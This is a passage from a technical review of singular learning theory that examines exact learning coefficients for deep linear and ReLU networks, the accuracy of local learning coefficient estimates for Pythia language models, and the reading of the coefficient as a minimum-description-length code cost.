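The formula gives λ = 50 for a single 10 × 10 matrix, which is a regular model. With four matrices λ is 38, and each further matrix lowers it by ½ until it reaches 36 at eight matrices. Adding more matrices after that doesn't change λ. Going from one matrix to eight raises the parameter count from 100 to 800 but cuts the effective dimension from 100 to 72.

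Depth has this effect because when the spare parts of the matrices are all small, their product is much smaller than any of them, and the loss barely changes. If the true matrix has rank 10, there is no spare width, and λ is 50 at every depth.

Lau and colleagues plotted λ for random networks with up to 800 layers and widths between 100 and 2,000, and found that it falls with depth. Part of this fall probably comes from choosing each network's true rank at random up to its narrowest width. The narrowest of 800 random widths will be close to 100, whereas the narrowest of three averages about 575, so their deeper networks also had simpler functions to represent. Depth still lowers λ when the true matrix stays the same, as in the 10-10-10 example.

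The parameter count can also change without affecting λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that when the true matrix is zero, the codimension does not depend on the order of the widths. In that case, λ is 9.5 for both a 10-2-10 network, which has 40 weights, and a 2-10-10 network, which has 120.

### Why λ is not 18

For a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2, the formula gives a learning coefficient of 42 for a width-10 network with two weight matrices and 39.5 for one with three. The coefficient falls to 36 in very deep networks of this width, which is still twice the 18 one might expect from halving the matrix's 36 free parameters.

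This is because λ depends on every matrix the network could represent, as well as the one it does compute. A 10-10-10 network can represent matrices of any rank up to 10, so when the true matrix has rank 2, the data have to rule out the other eight directions. If we narrow the hidden layer to two units, the network cannot represent a higher rank, and λ is exactly 18. Even for a true matrix of zero, which has no free parameters, the 10-10-10 network has λ = 37.5.

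Half the rank of the Hessian underestimates λ here. At a solution where both matrices have rank 2, small changes to the matrices can alter their product in only 36 independent directions to first order, so the Hessian has rank 36, which gives an estimate of 18. The spare part of each matrix is an 8 × 8 block of zeros. The loss depends on the product of these two blocks, so it rises only as the fourth power of the size of their entries. These 128 weights add nothing to the Hessian's rank but together add 24 to λ. That is about 0.19 per weight, less than the ¼ that a separate quartic direction contributes.

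### Testing the estimator against the formula

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size bands, from about a thousand to about a hundred million weights, and compared λ̂ for each with the true value from Aoyagi's formula. They drew the number of layers and the widths at random and the weights from a standard normal distribution. Each weight matrix had an even chance of being replaced by one of random lower rank, so that the true function would sometimes be simpler than the network. They computed the training outputs from the network's weights without adding noise.

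| Weights | Widths | Step size | Sampler steps | Training examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10 thousand | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 thousand | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
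| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

Lau and colleagues kept γ = 1 and β = 1/log n throughout and discarded the first 90% of each run. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across all six bands. They were also close when Lau and colleagues first trained each network by gradient descent for 50,000 steps and estimated the coefficient at the final weights. This matters because researchers do not know the exact minimum of a real network. The results support calling the estimates accurate, but Lau and colleagues only plot the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ for each band and do not quote a typical value.

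The accuracy of λ̂ depended on the step size. Too large a step inflates λ̂, and too small a step makes it too low because the sampler does not spread out fully. Larger networks needed smaller steps, and Lau and colleagues set the step size once per band rather than for each network. As a check, they computed how often an exact sampling method would have accepted each step, and they recommend an average acceptance probability of 0.9 to 0.95. Some networks fell well below this range, and Lau and colleagues warn that the estimates for those networks may be poor.

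Some runs diverged, and Lau and colleagues do not say how many failed in each band. They report about 600 runs, including failures, and the six bands add up to 545, but the two figures may not count the same runs. If the failures were mostly networks with steep or awkward losses, the remaining results make the method look somewhat better than it is on an arbitrary network.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain why the sampler can diverge. The loss of a network with L weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, so with two or more matrices its gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. Far from a minimum, a step can therefore overshoot to a point where the gradient is even steeper. Earlier work proved that basic Langevin sampling diverges under these conditions, and existing proofs that the stochastic version converges assume that these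 conditions don't hold. No theory yet explains why the sampler works close to a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was one that adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients.

The test conditions were also favourable. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, so in a one-layer network with half the squared error as its loss, every weight would have a curvature of about 33. The estimator's threshold, γ/(nβ), was far lower, at about 0.000014 for a million examples, so few directions that affect the loss are likely to fall below it. The threshold for Pythia was 10, so success on linear networks does not show that estimates with Pythia's settings are accurate. Lau and colleagues also say that their tuning advice comes largely from experience with deep linear networks, so it is less proven on the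 networks people most want to measure.

### A global formula and a local estimate

Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, while the estimator measures the local one at a single minimum. Lau and colleagues did not expect the two to differ much in deep linear networks, but said they were not certain.

They can differ noticeably. In the 10-10-10 network with a true matrix of rank 2, all of these solutions compute the same function:

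| Ranks of the two matrices | Half the Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 and 6 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 and 2 | 18 | 42 |

In the first row one matrix is invertible, so we can use the product of the two matrices as a coordinate in place of the other matrix. The loss is quadratic in the 100 entries of the product and flat in the remaining 100 directions, so the LLC is 50.

Lau and colleagues' procedure can produce solutions of this kind, since it may lower the rank of one matrix but not the other. A perfect estimator would then return 50, which would count as a 19% error when compared with the formula. A gap of that size is hard to see on the logarithmic axes they use for their main comparison. The gap can be larger in deep networks. With ten 10 × 10 matrices and a true matrix of zero, the formula gives 27.5, but a solution with one zero matrix and nine invertible ones has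 an LLC of 50.

If no matrix has its rank lowered, the true rank equals the narrowest width and every global minimum has the same LLC, so the comparison is exact. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark avoids the problem by generating solutions with different, known LLCs in the same network.

### Exact values for nonlinear networks

Furman and Lau say that nobody can check the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive more theoretical values. They did compare two samplers on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. One was the usual sampler, which uses small batches, and the other used the whole dataset at every step and corrected for errors due to step size. The two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that small batches did little harm, but both samplers could be wrong about λ in the same way, for example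 because the dataset is too small for the limit to apply.

Aoyagi extended the exact formula to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are on. After units that never switch on for the data are removed and the rest are divided into groups, the extended formula is the sum of the linear formula over the groups, with the bias counted as one more input.

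Suppose a ReLU network has 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, and every hidden unit forms its own group with rank 1. Each unit has 21 weights and contributes 10 to λ, so λ is 100, compared with 105 for a regular model with the same number of weights. The difference of 5 arises because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. A ReLU network that needs all of its units is therefore almost a regular model. Since nonlinear networks do not automatically have a small λ, the low estimates for large networks still need an explanation.

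Aoyagi also handles biases and softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Adding biases to both layers of the 10-10-10 linear network adds 20 parameters but raises λ by only 5, because the output biases can reproduce any effect of the hidden biases. With softmax, only differences between outputs matter, so a network with ten outputs has the same λ as one with nine. The softmax result uses squared error on the probabilities, whereas language models use cross-entropy.

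For smooth activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives an upper bound on λ. Suppose a network has one input, three tanh hidden units and one output, and the true output is zero. The bound is then half the number of terms counted from the power series of tanh, which has one term at each odd power. The powers of the counted terms can add up to at most 3, the number of input weights, and at most three terms can be counted, because there are three output weights. A term can be counted in part. The first term has power 1, which leaves 2, enough for two thirds of the second term, whose power is 3. The count is 5/3, so the bound is 5/6, while the baseline for six weights is 3.

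With one input, the bound agrees with the values derived in earlier work. With more inputs, it can be too high. In the 10-10-10 linear network it gives 50, but the true global value is 42. The bound is still useful for checking estimates, because an estimate well above it signals a sampling problem, but we can't use it to check whether a low estimate is right.

Models with two weights are now the best understood. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* builds on a method that plots the powers in each term of the loss as a point. For w₁² + w₂⁴ the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The line between them crosses the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3), and λ is the reciprocal of that coordinate, 3/4. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. The earlier method could search for one forever, but the new algorithm always finishes. The test cases include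 networks with polynomial activations that reuse the same two weights in every layer. In some of them λ falls as depth increases, as it does in deep linear networks.

Researchers also have exact values for some mixture models, Bayesian networks and restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of network with one visible and one hidden layer. A transformer is far more complicated because it alternates attention with nonlinear layers many times, and attention multiplies together quantities that depend on the weights. The exact formulas also assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true function, which is doubtful for human text. The largest exact tests therefore use networks with as many weights as a small language model but no nonlinearity. The nonlinear cases with exact values have at most one hidden layer or only two distinct weights.

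## Why estimates for large nonlinear networks are so small

Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models whose regular baselines, d/2, range from 7 million to 3.45 billion. They list these "unrealistic values" among the serious problems with current practice. An estimate of 300 for a model with a billion weights implies an effective dimension of 600, or less than one parameter for every million weights.

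A value that low is possible but would be surprising. The deep linear networks and ReLU networks with known coefficients have much higher ratios unless they are extremely deep or have many unnecessary units.

Much of the explanation lies in the estimator's settings. They differ greatly from those that Lau and colleagues used in their largest tests on deep linear networks:

| | Deep linear networks | Pythia |
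|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 100 million | 14 million to 6.9 billion |
| nβ | 72,000 | 30 |
| Localization strength γ | 1 | 300 |
| Curvature threshold γ/(nβ) | 0.000014 | 10 |
| Sampler steps per chain | 50,000 | 100 or 200 |

Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains from each Pythia checkpoint, with 200 steps for models below a billion weights and 100 for larger ones. They used a preconditioned sampler and batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU. At the same speed, chains of 50,000 steps would take about ten weeks.

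### Which directions the settings can detect

On a quadratic loss, λ̂ is half of N_eff, so at Pythia's settings a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + 10) to the estimate. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.005, one with curvature 10 contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 1,000 contributes 0.495. Each of these directions contributes ½ to the true coefficient.

Nearly flat directions can add noticeably to the estimate if there are enough of them. A billion directions with a curvature of one millionth add about 50 to it, but they add 500 million to λ. An estimate of 100 could come from about 200 sharply curved directions, two billion of these nearly flat ones, or a mixture, and we cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

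This arithmetic is only a quadratic approximation. It is probably a rough one for Pythia, because the samples lie far from the trained weights.

### How much worse the sampled models are

The average excess loss of the sampled models is λ̂/(nβ), which is 3.3 nats for an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30. Urdshals and colleagues define the loss as cross-entropy per token, so the sampled models give the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained model does, as a geometric average. The LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerated excess loss goes to zero, and 3.3 nats is far from that limit.

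The same relation limits how large the estimate can get. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave each equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Even if the trained model had zero loss, sampled models with that loss would produce an estimate of only about 325. A higher estimate requires sampled models that do worse than uniform guessing, and damaged networks don't seem to do much worse. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran chains on the billion-weight Pythia model and measured its loss at predicting closing brackets. When they removed the loss gradient, so that the chain was almost pure noise, the loss rose from 1.4 to 11.6 nats.

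So with nβ = 30, estimates will be at most a few hundred for almost any language model, whatever its size. If a network's true coefficient were a million, we would need nβ to be 10 million to get samples only 0.1 nats worse than the trained model. That is the prescribed value for a dataset of about 190 million tokens.

At the prescribed temperature, β = 1/log n, an nβ of 30 corresponds to about 150 data points. If each token is a data point, that is less than a tenth of one 2,048-token context. Urdshals and colleagues justify their theory by treating a whole context as one data point, which makes the mismatch worse. The loss of a data point is then about 2,000 times the loss per token, so the same sampler has an nβ of 0.015, while the prescribed temperature never gives a value below 2.7.

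Watanabe's theorem allows β to be any fixed multiple of 1/log n. Urdshals and colleagues computed the trained model's loss on 256 contexts, or about 520,000 tokens, for which the prescribed nβ is about 40,000. They used nβ = 30, which is 0.00075 times that. The theorem guarantees the right leading term as n grows with the multiple held fixed, but it doesn't bound the error at nβ = 30.

### Temperature as resolution

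Even if the estimator cannot detect weak directions, it may still measure something meaningful about the strong ones. Chen and Murfet (2025) develop this idea for models of text in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial" that sets how much detail in the data affects the estimate.

In a hypothetical network, 50 weights encode common patterns, each with a curvature of 100. Another 10,000 weights encode rare facts, each with a curvature of only 0.001, because a fact that matters for one token in 100,000 has little effect on the average loss. The true coefficient is 5,025. With γ = 300, a perfect sampler on this quadratic loss would return 23 at nβ = 30, almost all of it from the common patterns. At nβ = 40,000 it would return about 613, almost all from the rare facts.

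Chen and Murfet's own argument is about the data. They treat the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a large matrix and decompose it into patterns, which they call modes, ordered by strength. Removing the weak modes gives a simplified distribution that keeps the dominant patterns. They then compare two sampling chains that start at the same weights and receive the same random noise, one using the real data and the other using the simplified data. For a constant step size and enough data, and leaving out terms that can be made as small as we like, the two estimates differ by less than

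nβ Q A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

A bounds the difference between the gradients of the two losses, and B bounds the difference between the losses. Q is the steepest slope of the loss, and M is the fastest rate at which its gradient changes. If A and B are small, the weak modes hardly affect the estimate, so it describes the simplified distribution.

Both terms of the bound grow with nβ. If the two losses differ by up to 0.001 nats, the second term is 0.06 at nβ = 30 and 80 at nβ = 40,000. The weak modes therefore cannot make much difference at low nβ. They might at high nβ, but the bound does not show that they will.

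Chen and Murfet assume that A and B are small and give two reasons to expect this. A network has limited capacity, so there may be no change to its weights that brings it closer to a rare pattern it cannot store. Networks also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so early in training there may be little gradient for the fine ones. The argument would also explain why estimates are stable at weights that do not minimize the population loss, since those weights may be close to a minimum for the simplified data.

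However, the theorem requires M to be smaller than the curvature threshold, γ/(nβ). M is at least as large as the greatest curvature, so every direction must lie below the threshold. At Pythia's settings, no curvature in the region may exceed 10, and every direction contributes less than ¼. The proof therefore leaves out the sharply curved directions, which the estimator detects best. Urdshals and colleagues rely on the idea of temperature as resolution, but say that the effect is not yet fully understood.

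### Errors from the sampler

So far we have assumed that the sampler draws correctly from its target distribution. A real chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the loss rises as the weights spread out. If the chain is too short, the average includes too many of these low early values and the estimate is too low.

If we ignore preconditioning, the variance in a flat direction approaches its final value over roughly 1/(ηγ) steps, where η is the step size. That is about three steps for Pythia-14M, with a step size of 0.001, and about 1,100 steps for Pythia-6.9B, with a step size of 0.000003. After 100 steps, the variance for Pythia-6.9B has reached only 9% of its final value. Sharply curved directions settle much sooner, so the shortfall is mainly in the weakly curved ones. Preconditioning may shorten these times considerably.

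Ji and colleagues ran short chains on individual attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the other main component of a transformer). In 90% of about 20,000 runs, the loss was still climbing, averaging higher in the second half of the final 60 samples than in the first. Averaging only those 60 samples typically gave estimates 1.9 times higher than averaging the whole chain.

A step that is too large raises the estimate. With Pythia-14M's step size and no preconditioning, a direction with a curvature of 60 would contribute about 0.9 to the estimate instead of 0.43, and one with a curvature above about 123 would make the chain diverge.

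The estimate is also too low if the chain reaches a lower loss than at w*. Ji and colleagues tested settings close to the usual ones on the full billion-weight model and five of its components, at four stages of training. They used γ = 100, nβ = 636 (the prescribed value for their data) and 160 steps. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, and with a step size of 0.00001 the median was −172. The gradient steps fine-tuned the model on the small set of bracket strings. For the full model at the end of training, the loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 nats, which corresponds to an estimate of about −360. With a step ten times larger, the chain diverged and the loss rose to 3.42 nats, which corresponds to about +1,300.

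Pythia's developers did not train it to complete brackets, so its weights are not a minimum of the bracket-completion loss, and negative estimates are less surprising on that task than on ordinary text. Ji and colleagues also used the plain sampler, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned one. Adaptive samplers of that type did best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests. The negative estimates are not direct evidence about the published Pythia values, but they do show how much the step size can matter.

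The distance the sampler travels is harder to dismiss. Ji and colleagues calculated that keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size would take a pull towards w* of strength γ ≈ 700,000, which is so strong that the loss gradient would have a negligible effect on the samples. By the same relation, at γ = 300 a weight that the loss does not constrain could move by more than twice its typical size. With weights free to move that far, it is unsurprising that the sampled models lose several nats.

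Theory is of little help in correcting these errors because the existing convergence proofs assume conditions that neural networks do not always meet. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the estimator is likely biased even in the limit, by an amount that depends on the step size, and the size of this bias is an open problem. Some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so we cannot infer the sign of the total. But these errors are not the main reason the estimates are low, since the limit of a few hundred at nβ = 30 applies even to a perfect sampler.

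### Does the count level off?

If a network had a few hundred sharply curved directions and the rest were almost exactly flat, a low estimate would be right. The list of curvatures would have a gap, and the estimate would stop rising once the threshold fell into it.

Ji and colleagues looked for this in the billion-weight Pythia model without relying on the sampler. They measured the change in loss as the divergence from the trained model's own predictions, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. They approximated the full set of curvatures for each of the model's 144 components at 154 stages of training and used the quadratic formula to calculate the estimate at many thresholds.

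They found no gap. At high thresholds the estimate was proportional to the sum of the curvatures. At lower thresholds it began to act as a count of directions, but the count kept growing as the threshold fell. At the lowest thresholds, a hundredfold reduction raised the estimate about fifteenfold. These components therefore have no clear cutoff between directions that the data determine and directions that they don't.

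Ji and colleagues used the same experiments to test how accurate the quadratic formula is. They limited the perturbations to a region where the model's predictions barely changed, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats. In that region, quartic terms in the loss typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. So an estimate taken close enough to w* for the model to keep working is almost exactly half of N_eff. The singular structure that distinguishes the LLC from a curvature count may matter at finer thresholds, but it has little effect at this scale. These results come from one model on one artificial task, with each component measured separately.

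A much smaller network gives a different picture. Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network to solve a heat equation. The loss is the mean squared residual, meaning the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. The estimated LLC was about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random starting point tested, although the trained weights differed greatly. The paper gives the parameter count as 20,601, which makes d/2 about 10,300. (That count fits three hidden layers of 100 units. The two layers of 50 that the paper describes would have 2,751 weights, but d/2 would still be over 100 times the estimate.)

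This estimate is better founded than Pythia's in some ways. Barajas-Solano used β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and the No-U-Turn Sampler, a well-tested method that uses the whole dataset at each step. The threshold was about 0.02. Barajas-Solano also varied σ, the assumed size of the noise in the residuals. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies every curvature by 100, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold a hundredfold. The estimates rose only slightly, as we would expect if about 19 directions were well determined and the rest nearly flat. At σ = 0.01 the estimates were often negative, and Barajas-Solano rejected that setting.

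Two features of the experiment still lower the estimate. The estimator checked the equation at only 256 points. When the residuals are small, these points can give the loss appreciable curvature in at most 256 directions, so on the quadratic approximation the estimate cannot exceed 128, however many weights the network has. The samples were also far less accurate than the trained network. At σ = 1, an estimate of 9.5 implies a mean squared residual of about 0.4, compared with 0.00002 after training and about 20 for a network that outputs zero everywhere. Barajas-Solano says it is not obvious whether σ = 1 makes the estimate too high or too low.

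### Underestimate or coarser measurement

The Pythia values are probably far too low as estimates of the exponent λ. With these settings, the estimate would be a few hundred at most whether the true coefficient were a thousand or a hundred million. We also cannot conclude that λ is close to d/2, because nobody knows how much of a transformer's parameter space is exactly degenerate.

The alternative is to drop the claim about λ and treat the estimate as a measure of complexity at a chosen resolution, which can still be accurate even if it misses finer structure. Urdshals and colleagues take a cautious version of this position. They hold the settings fixed while following one model through training, hypothesizing that temperature then does not distort the comparison, and they check the estimates against how far each model can be compressed.

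For this second reading to work, the estimate must depend only on the network, the data, nβ and γ, so it must not change when we lengthen the chain or reduce the step size. This is straightforward to check on the smallest Pythia models, where long chains are feasible. If the values changed, the estimates would partly measure the sampler and would not be a sound measure of complexity at any resolution.

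Deep linear networks offer another test, because their true coefficients are known. Running the estimator on them with a threshold of 10 would show how far its estimates fall below λ. It would also show whether networks with a higher λ still get higher estimates, or whether the estimates follow the total curvature instead.

Researchers could test Chen and Murfet's account by training a network on artificial text whose patterns have known frequencies, then estimating its LLC with and without the rarest patterns in the data. If the account is right, removing those patterns should barely change the estimate at low nβ, and any larger change should appear only as nβ rises.

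The most direct way to learn about λ itself would be to lower the threshold step by step for a whole language model, running the chains long enough to settle. If the estimate stayed level while the threshold fell by several factors of ten, that would support reading twice the estimate as an effective dimension. If it kept rising, as it did for the components of the billion-weight Pythia model, any effective dimension quoted for the network would mean little unless the threshold was reported with it.

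## The learning coefficient as a description length

The effective dimension expresses λ as a number of parameters. The other common reading, which comes from the λ log n term in the free energy, expresses it as a number of bits. Suppose we want to send someone a dataset of n examples in as few bits as possible, and they have our network's architecture but not its trained weights. The number of extra bits we need because they don't know the weights grows as λ log n.

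### Codes and probabilities

A good code gives short strings of bits to likely messages and long strings to unlikely ones. If the sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution, they can build a code in which a dataset with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, give or take one bit for the whole dataset. For example, a dataset with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Conversely, the string lengths of any code that the receiver can decode without separators define a probability distribution. We therefore can't shorten some messages without lengthening others, unless the code was wasteful.

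The total training loss nL_n(w) is the negative log probability that the weights w assign to all n outputs. It is therefore the length of the code needed to send the outputs to someone who has the inputs and the weights. With natural logarithms, this length is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing between models by code length, a principle called minimum description length. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes it as the idea that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of it. The description must cover the model as well as the data, because a receiver has to be able to decode it.

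### Two-part codes

The simplest solution is a two-part code, in which the sender first describes a model and then sends the data encoded with it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives an example with nine candidate codes. The sender finds the code that compresses the data best, sends its number, and then sends the encoded data. The number takes about 3 bits regardless of the amount of data, so on a large dataset the two-part code does almost as well as the best of the nine.

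We have to round a parameter before sending it, because an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time and we want to send the results of 1,000 flips. Sending one bit per flip takes 1,000 bits, while a code built on the true probability of 0.3 takes about 881. If the receiver doesn't know the probability, we can round our best estimate of it to one of 32 evenly spaced values, which takes 5 bits to send. Rounding makes the data code less than one bit longer, so the total is about 887. The redundancy, or the extra length compared with the code built on the true probability, is about 6 bits.

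A grid ten times finer would add 3.3 bits to the first part and remove less than one bit from the second. A grid ten times coarser would shorten the first part by 3.3 bits, but a bad rounding could then add around 100 bits to the second.

The best spacing is about 1/√n, because the loss per example rises as the square of the rounding error. A spacing of 1/√n raises the loss by about 1/n per example, which is a constant amount over n examples. The grid then has about √n values, and naming one of them takes ½ log n. A regular model with d parameters needs this for each parameter, so its redundancy is

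(d/2) log n

plus a constant. Other codes have the same leading term. Grünwald and Roos describe one, normalized maximum likelihood, that needs no grid, and for a coin its extra cost is also within a constant of ½ log n. At 1,000 flips it comes to about 5.3 bits, compared with 5.0 for ½ log₂ n.

### The free energy is a code length

A one-part code can avoid sending the weights at all. The sender and receiver agree on a prior over the weights and average the likelihood of the data over it. This gives every possible dataset a single probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the length of its code. It is also the free energy, so the expansion of the free energy is directly a statement about code length:

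n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The first term is the code length of the data for a receiver who knows w*. The other terms are, up to a constant, the extra length needed when the receiver does not know w*.

This Bayesian code is never longer than a two-part code that uses the same prior over a grid, because it adds up the contributions of all the grid points instead of using only one. It is equivalent to predicting the examples one at a time, each from those before it. Grünwald and Roos note that, for a coin, a particular Bayesian code is the same as predicting heads with probability (heads so far + ½)/(flips so far + 1). In general, the expected excess loss after k examples is about λ/k. Adding this up over n examples gives about λ log n, which connects the description length to how fast a Bayesian learner improves.

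### A two-part code for singular models

The Bayesian code does not show what the receiver learns about the weights, because it never sends them. A two-part code does, but an evenly spaced grid in weight space is wasteful for a singular model, since many grid points compute almost the same function. Urdshals and colleagues therefore put their grid on the distributions that the network can produce. Their code works as follows:

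1. The sender and receiver choose a loss tolerance ε and list a finite set of distributions. Every distribution that the network can produce must be within ε of one on the list, measured by the average extra nats per example from using the wrong distribution (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
2. They give each listed distribution a probability equal to the share of parameter volume that lies within ε of it. Naming the distribution then costs log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), where Vol(W) is the volume of all allowed weights and V(ε) is the volume near that distribution.
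3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and names a close one from the list.
4. The sender encodes the data with the listed distribution.

The code gives shorter descriptions to functions that many weight settings can produce. Suppose a toy network computes w₁w₂²x, with both weights between −1 and 1, and its excess loss is the squared error in the coefficient of x. At a tolerance of one millionth, about 6% of weight settings are close enough to the zero function, so describing it takes 4.0 bits. Only 0.04% are close enough to the function ½x, so describing that takes 11.2 bits. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter adds 1.7 bits for the zero function and 3.3 bits for ½x, in line with their learning coefficients of ¼ and ½.

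If ε is proportional to 1/n, the listed distribution adds only a bounded amount to the length of the data. The volume law then turns the cost of naming it into the main result, that the redundancy is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and we get Rissanen's formula back.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the shares of volume are only approximately probabilities, because the regions around neighbouring distributions can overlap. The overlap needn't affect the result. If no setting of the weights belongs to more than k regions, lengthening every name by log k gives a valid code, and log k is constant unless k grows with n. The theorem shows that such a code exists, but nobody could use it for a real network, because that would require knowing the volume around every listed distribution.

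### Why the grid has a scale of 1/n

The data determine the true distribution only to within about 1/n. Even the best-fitting distribution is typically this far from the truth, because it also fits the noise in the sample. A much finer grid would therefore use extra bits to record noise without shortening the encoding of the data.

A coarser grid, with a tolerance ε that is g times larger, shortens the name of the distribution by λ log g nats, but rounding can then add up to about g times as many nats to the encoding of the data. Ignoring constants, we want to minimize λ log(1/ε) + nε, which is smallest at ε = λ/n. For the 10-10-10 linear network with λ = 42 and a million examples, this tolerance is 0.000042, and rounding adds up to 42 nats over the whole dataset. A tolerance ten times larger would shorten the name by 97 nats but could lengthen the encoding of the data by 378. A tolerance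 ten times smaller would lengthen the name by 97 nats and shorten the encoding of the data by at most 38.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on four main assumptions:

- some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly (the distribution is realizable);
- the examples are independent draws from that distribution;
- there are finitely many possible outcomes;
- every distribution in the model gives every outcome at least some fixed positive probability.

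It also needs bounded weights and an analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. ReLU networks do not meet the analyticity condition as they stand.

The assumption that the set of outcomes is finite is the least worrying, since Urdshals and colleagues make it for ease of exposition and see no fundamental obstacle to removing it. A network with bounded weights and a softmax output also meets the fourth assumption automatically.

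Realizability matters more. If the loss of the best available weights is 0.01 nats per token higher than that of the true distribution, the gap adds up to about 14 million bits over a billion tokens. We can still compare codes with the best model instead of the true distribution, but λ log n is then a small part of the total redundancy.

Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption that data are independent a "severe theoretical weakness" for language. Counting each full context as one example is a reasonable way around this for pretraining, but they say the theory does not yet explain gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

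Treating contexts as outcomes also loosens the proof's bound on the code length. The proof compares volumes using a constant at least as large as the number of possible outcomes, which leaves the code length uncertain by up to about λ times the logarithm of that constant. With 50,000 tokens as the outcomes, the uncertainty is about 11λ nats, while the leading term, λ log n, is 21λ for a billion tokens. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, the uncertainty is about 22,000λ. The true constant term in the code length may be much smaller, but the proof does not rule out one much larger than λ log n at any realistic n.

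### Halving the error inside a known neighbourhood

Lau and colleagues consider a ball around w* and count the bits needed to specify the low-loss region within it. This number is the negative base-2 logarithm of the region's share of the ball's volume. By the volume law, halving a small tolerance divides the region's volume by 2^λ when m = 1, so the local coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

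Halving the error takes half a bit for each regular parameter, because halving a quadratic loss means locating the parameter √2 times more precisely. The round bowl w₁² + w₂² has two such parameters, so it takes 1 bit. The cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂⁴ takes a quarter of a bit. For the 10-10-10 linear network, each halving takes 42 bits, compared with 100 for a regular model with as many weights.

This count assumes that the receiver already knows where the ball is, and specifying the ball can take far more bits than locating a point inside it. Suppose a network has a billion weights and we replace the ball with a box that covers a tenth of each weight's range. Specifying that box takes 3.3 bits per weight, or about 415 megabytes. Many boxes may contain equivalent networks, which reduces the number of bits needed. For example, we can reorder the hidden units of a layer without changing the network's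 function, but with 5,000 units this saves only about 54,000 bits.

In the global theorem, the O(1) term includes the description length needed to locate the right region. This length doesn't grow with n, so it becomes negligible compared with λ log n once n is large enough, but for a large network that may require an impossible amount of data.

### From nats to bits

To get bits, we use the base-2 logarithm and multiply by λ:

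| Case | Coefficient | Examples n | Coefficient × log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 linear network | 42 | 1 million | 837 bits |
| Regular model with 200 weights | 100 | 1 million | 1,993 bits |
| Language model, using an estimate | 300 | 1 billion | about 9,000 bits |
| Regular model with a billion weights | 500 million | 1 billion | about 15 billion bits |

The multiplicity m makes little difference here. The linear network with an extra layer has λ = 39.5 and m = 3, which gives 787 bits, or 780 after subtracting the log log n term.

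The last row comes to 15 bits per weight, or 1.9 gigabytes, close to the size of a file that stores each weight in 16 bits. The third row comes to about one kilobyte, which is too small to hold a language model's weights even with the best possible compression. If a model could recite 3,000 random digits from its training data, its weights would have to contain about 10,000 bits (1.2 kilobytes) for those digits alone. Urdshals and colleagues note that language models use a large fraction of their capacity for memorization.

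The kilobyte figure leaves out the bits needed to locate the neighbourhood and every other constant term. It also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether to count data in tokens or contexts. A billion tokens make about 488,000 contexts of 2,048 tokens, so counting contexts lowers the figure from 9,000 bits to about 5,700, even though λ stays the same. The full code length wouldn't change, because the constant term would change to compensate. The figure also relies on an estimate of λ in the hundreds, which depends largely on the estimator's settings.

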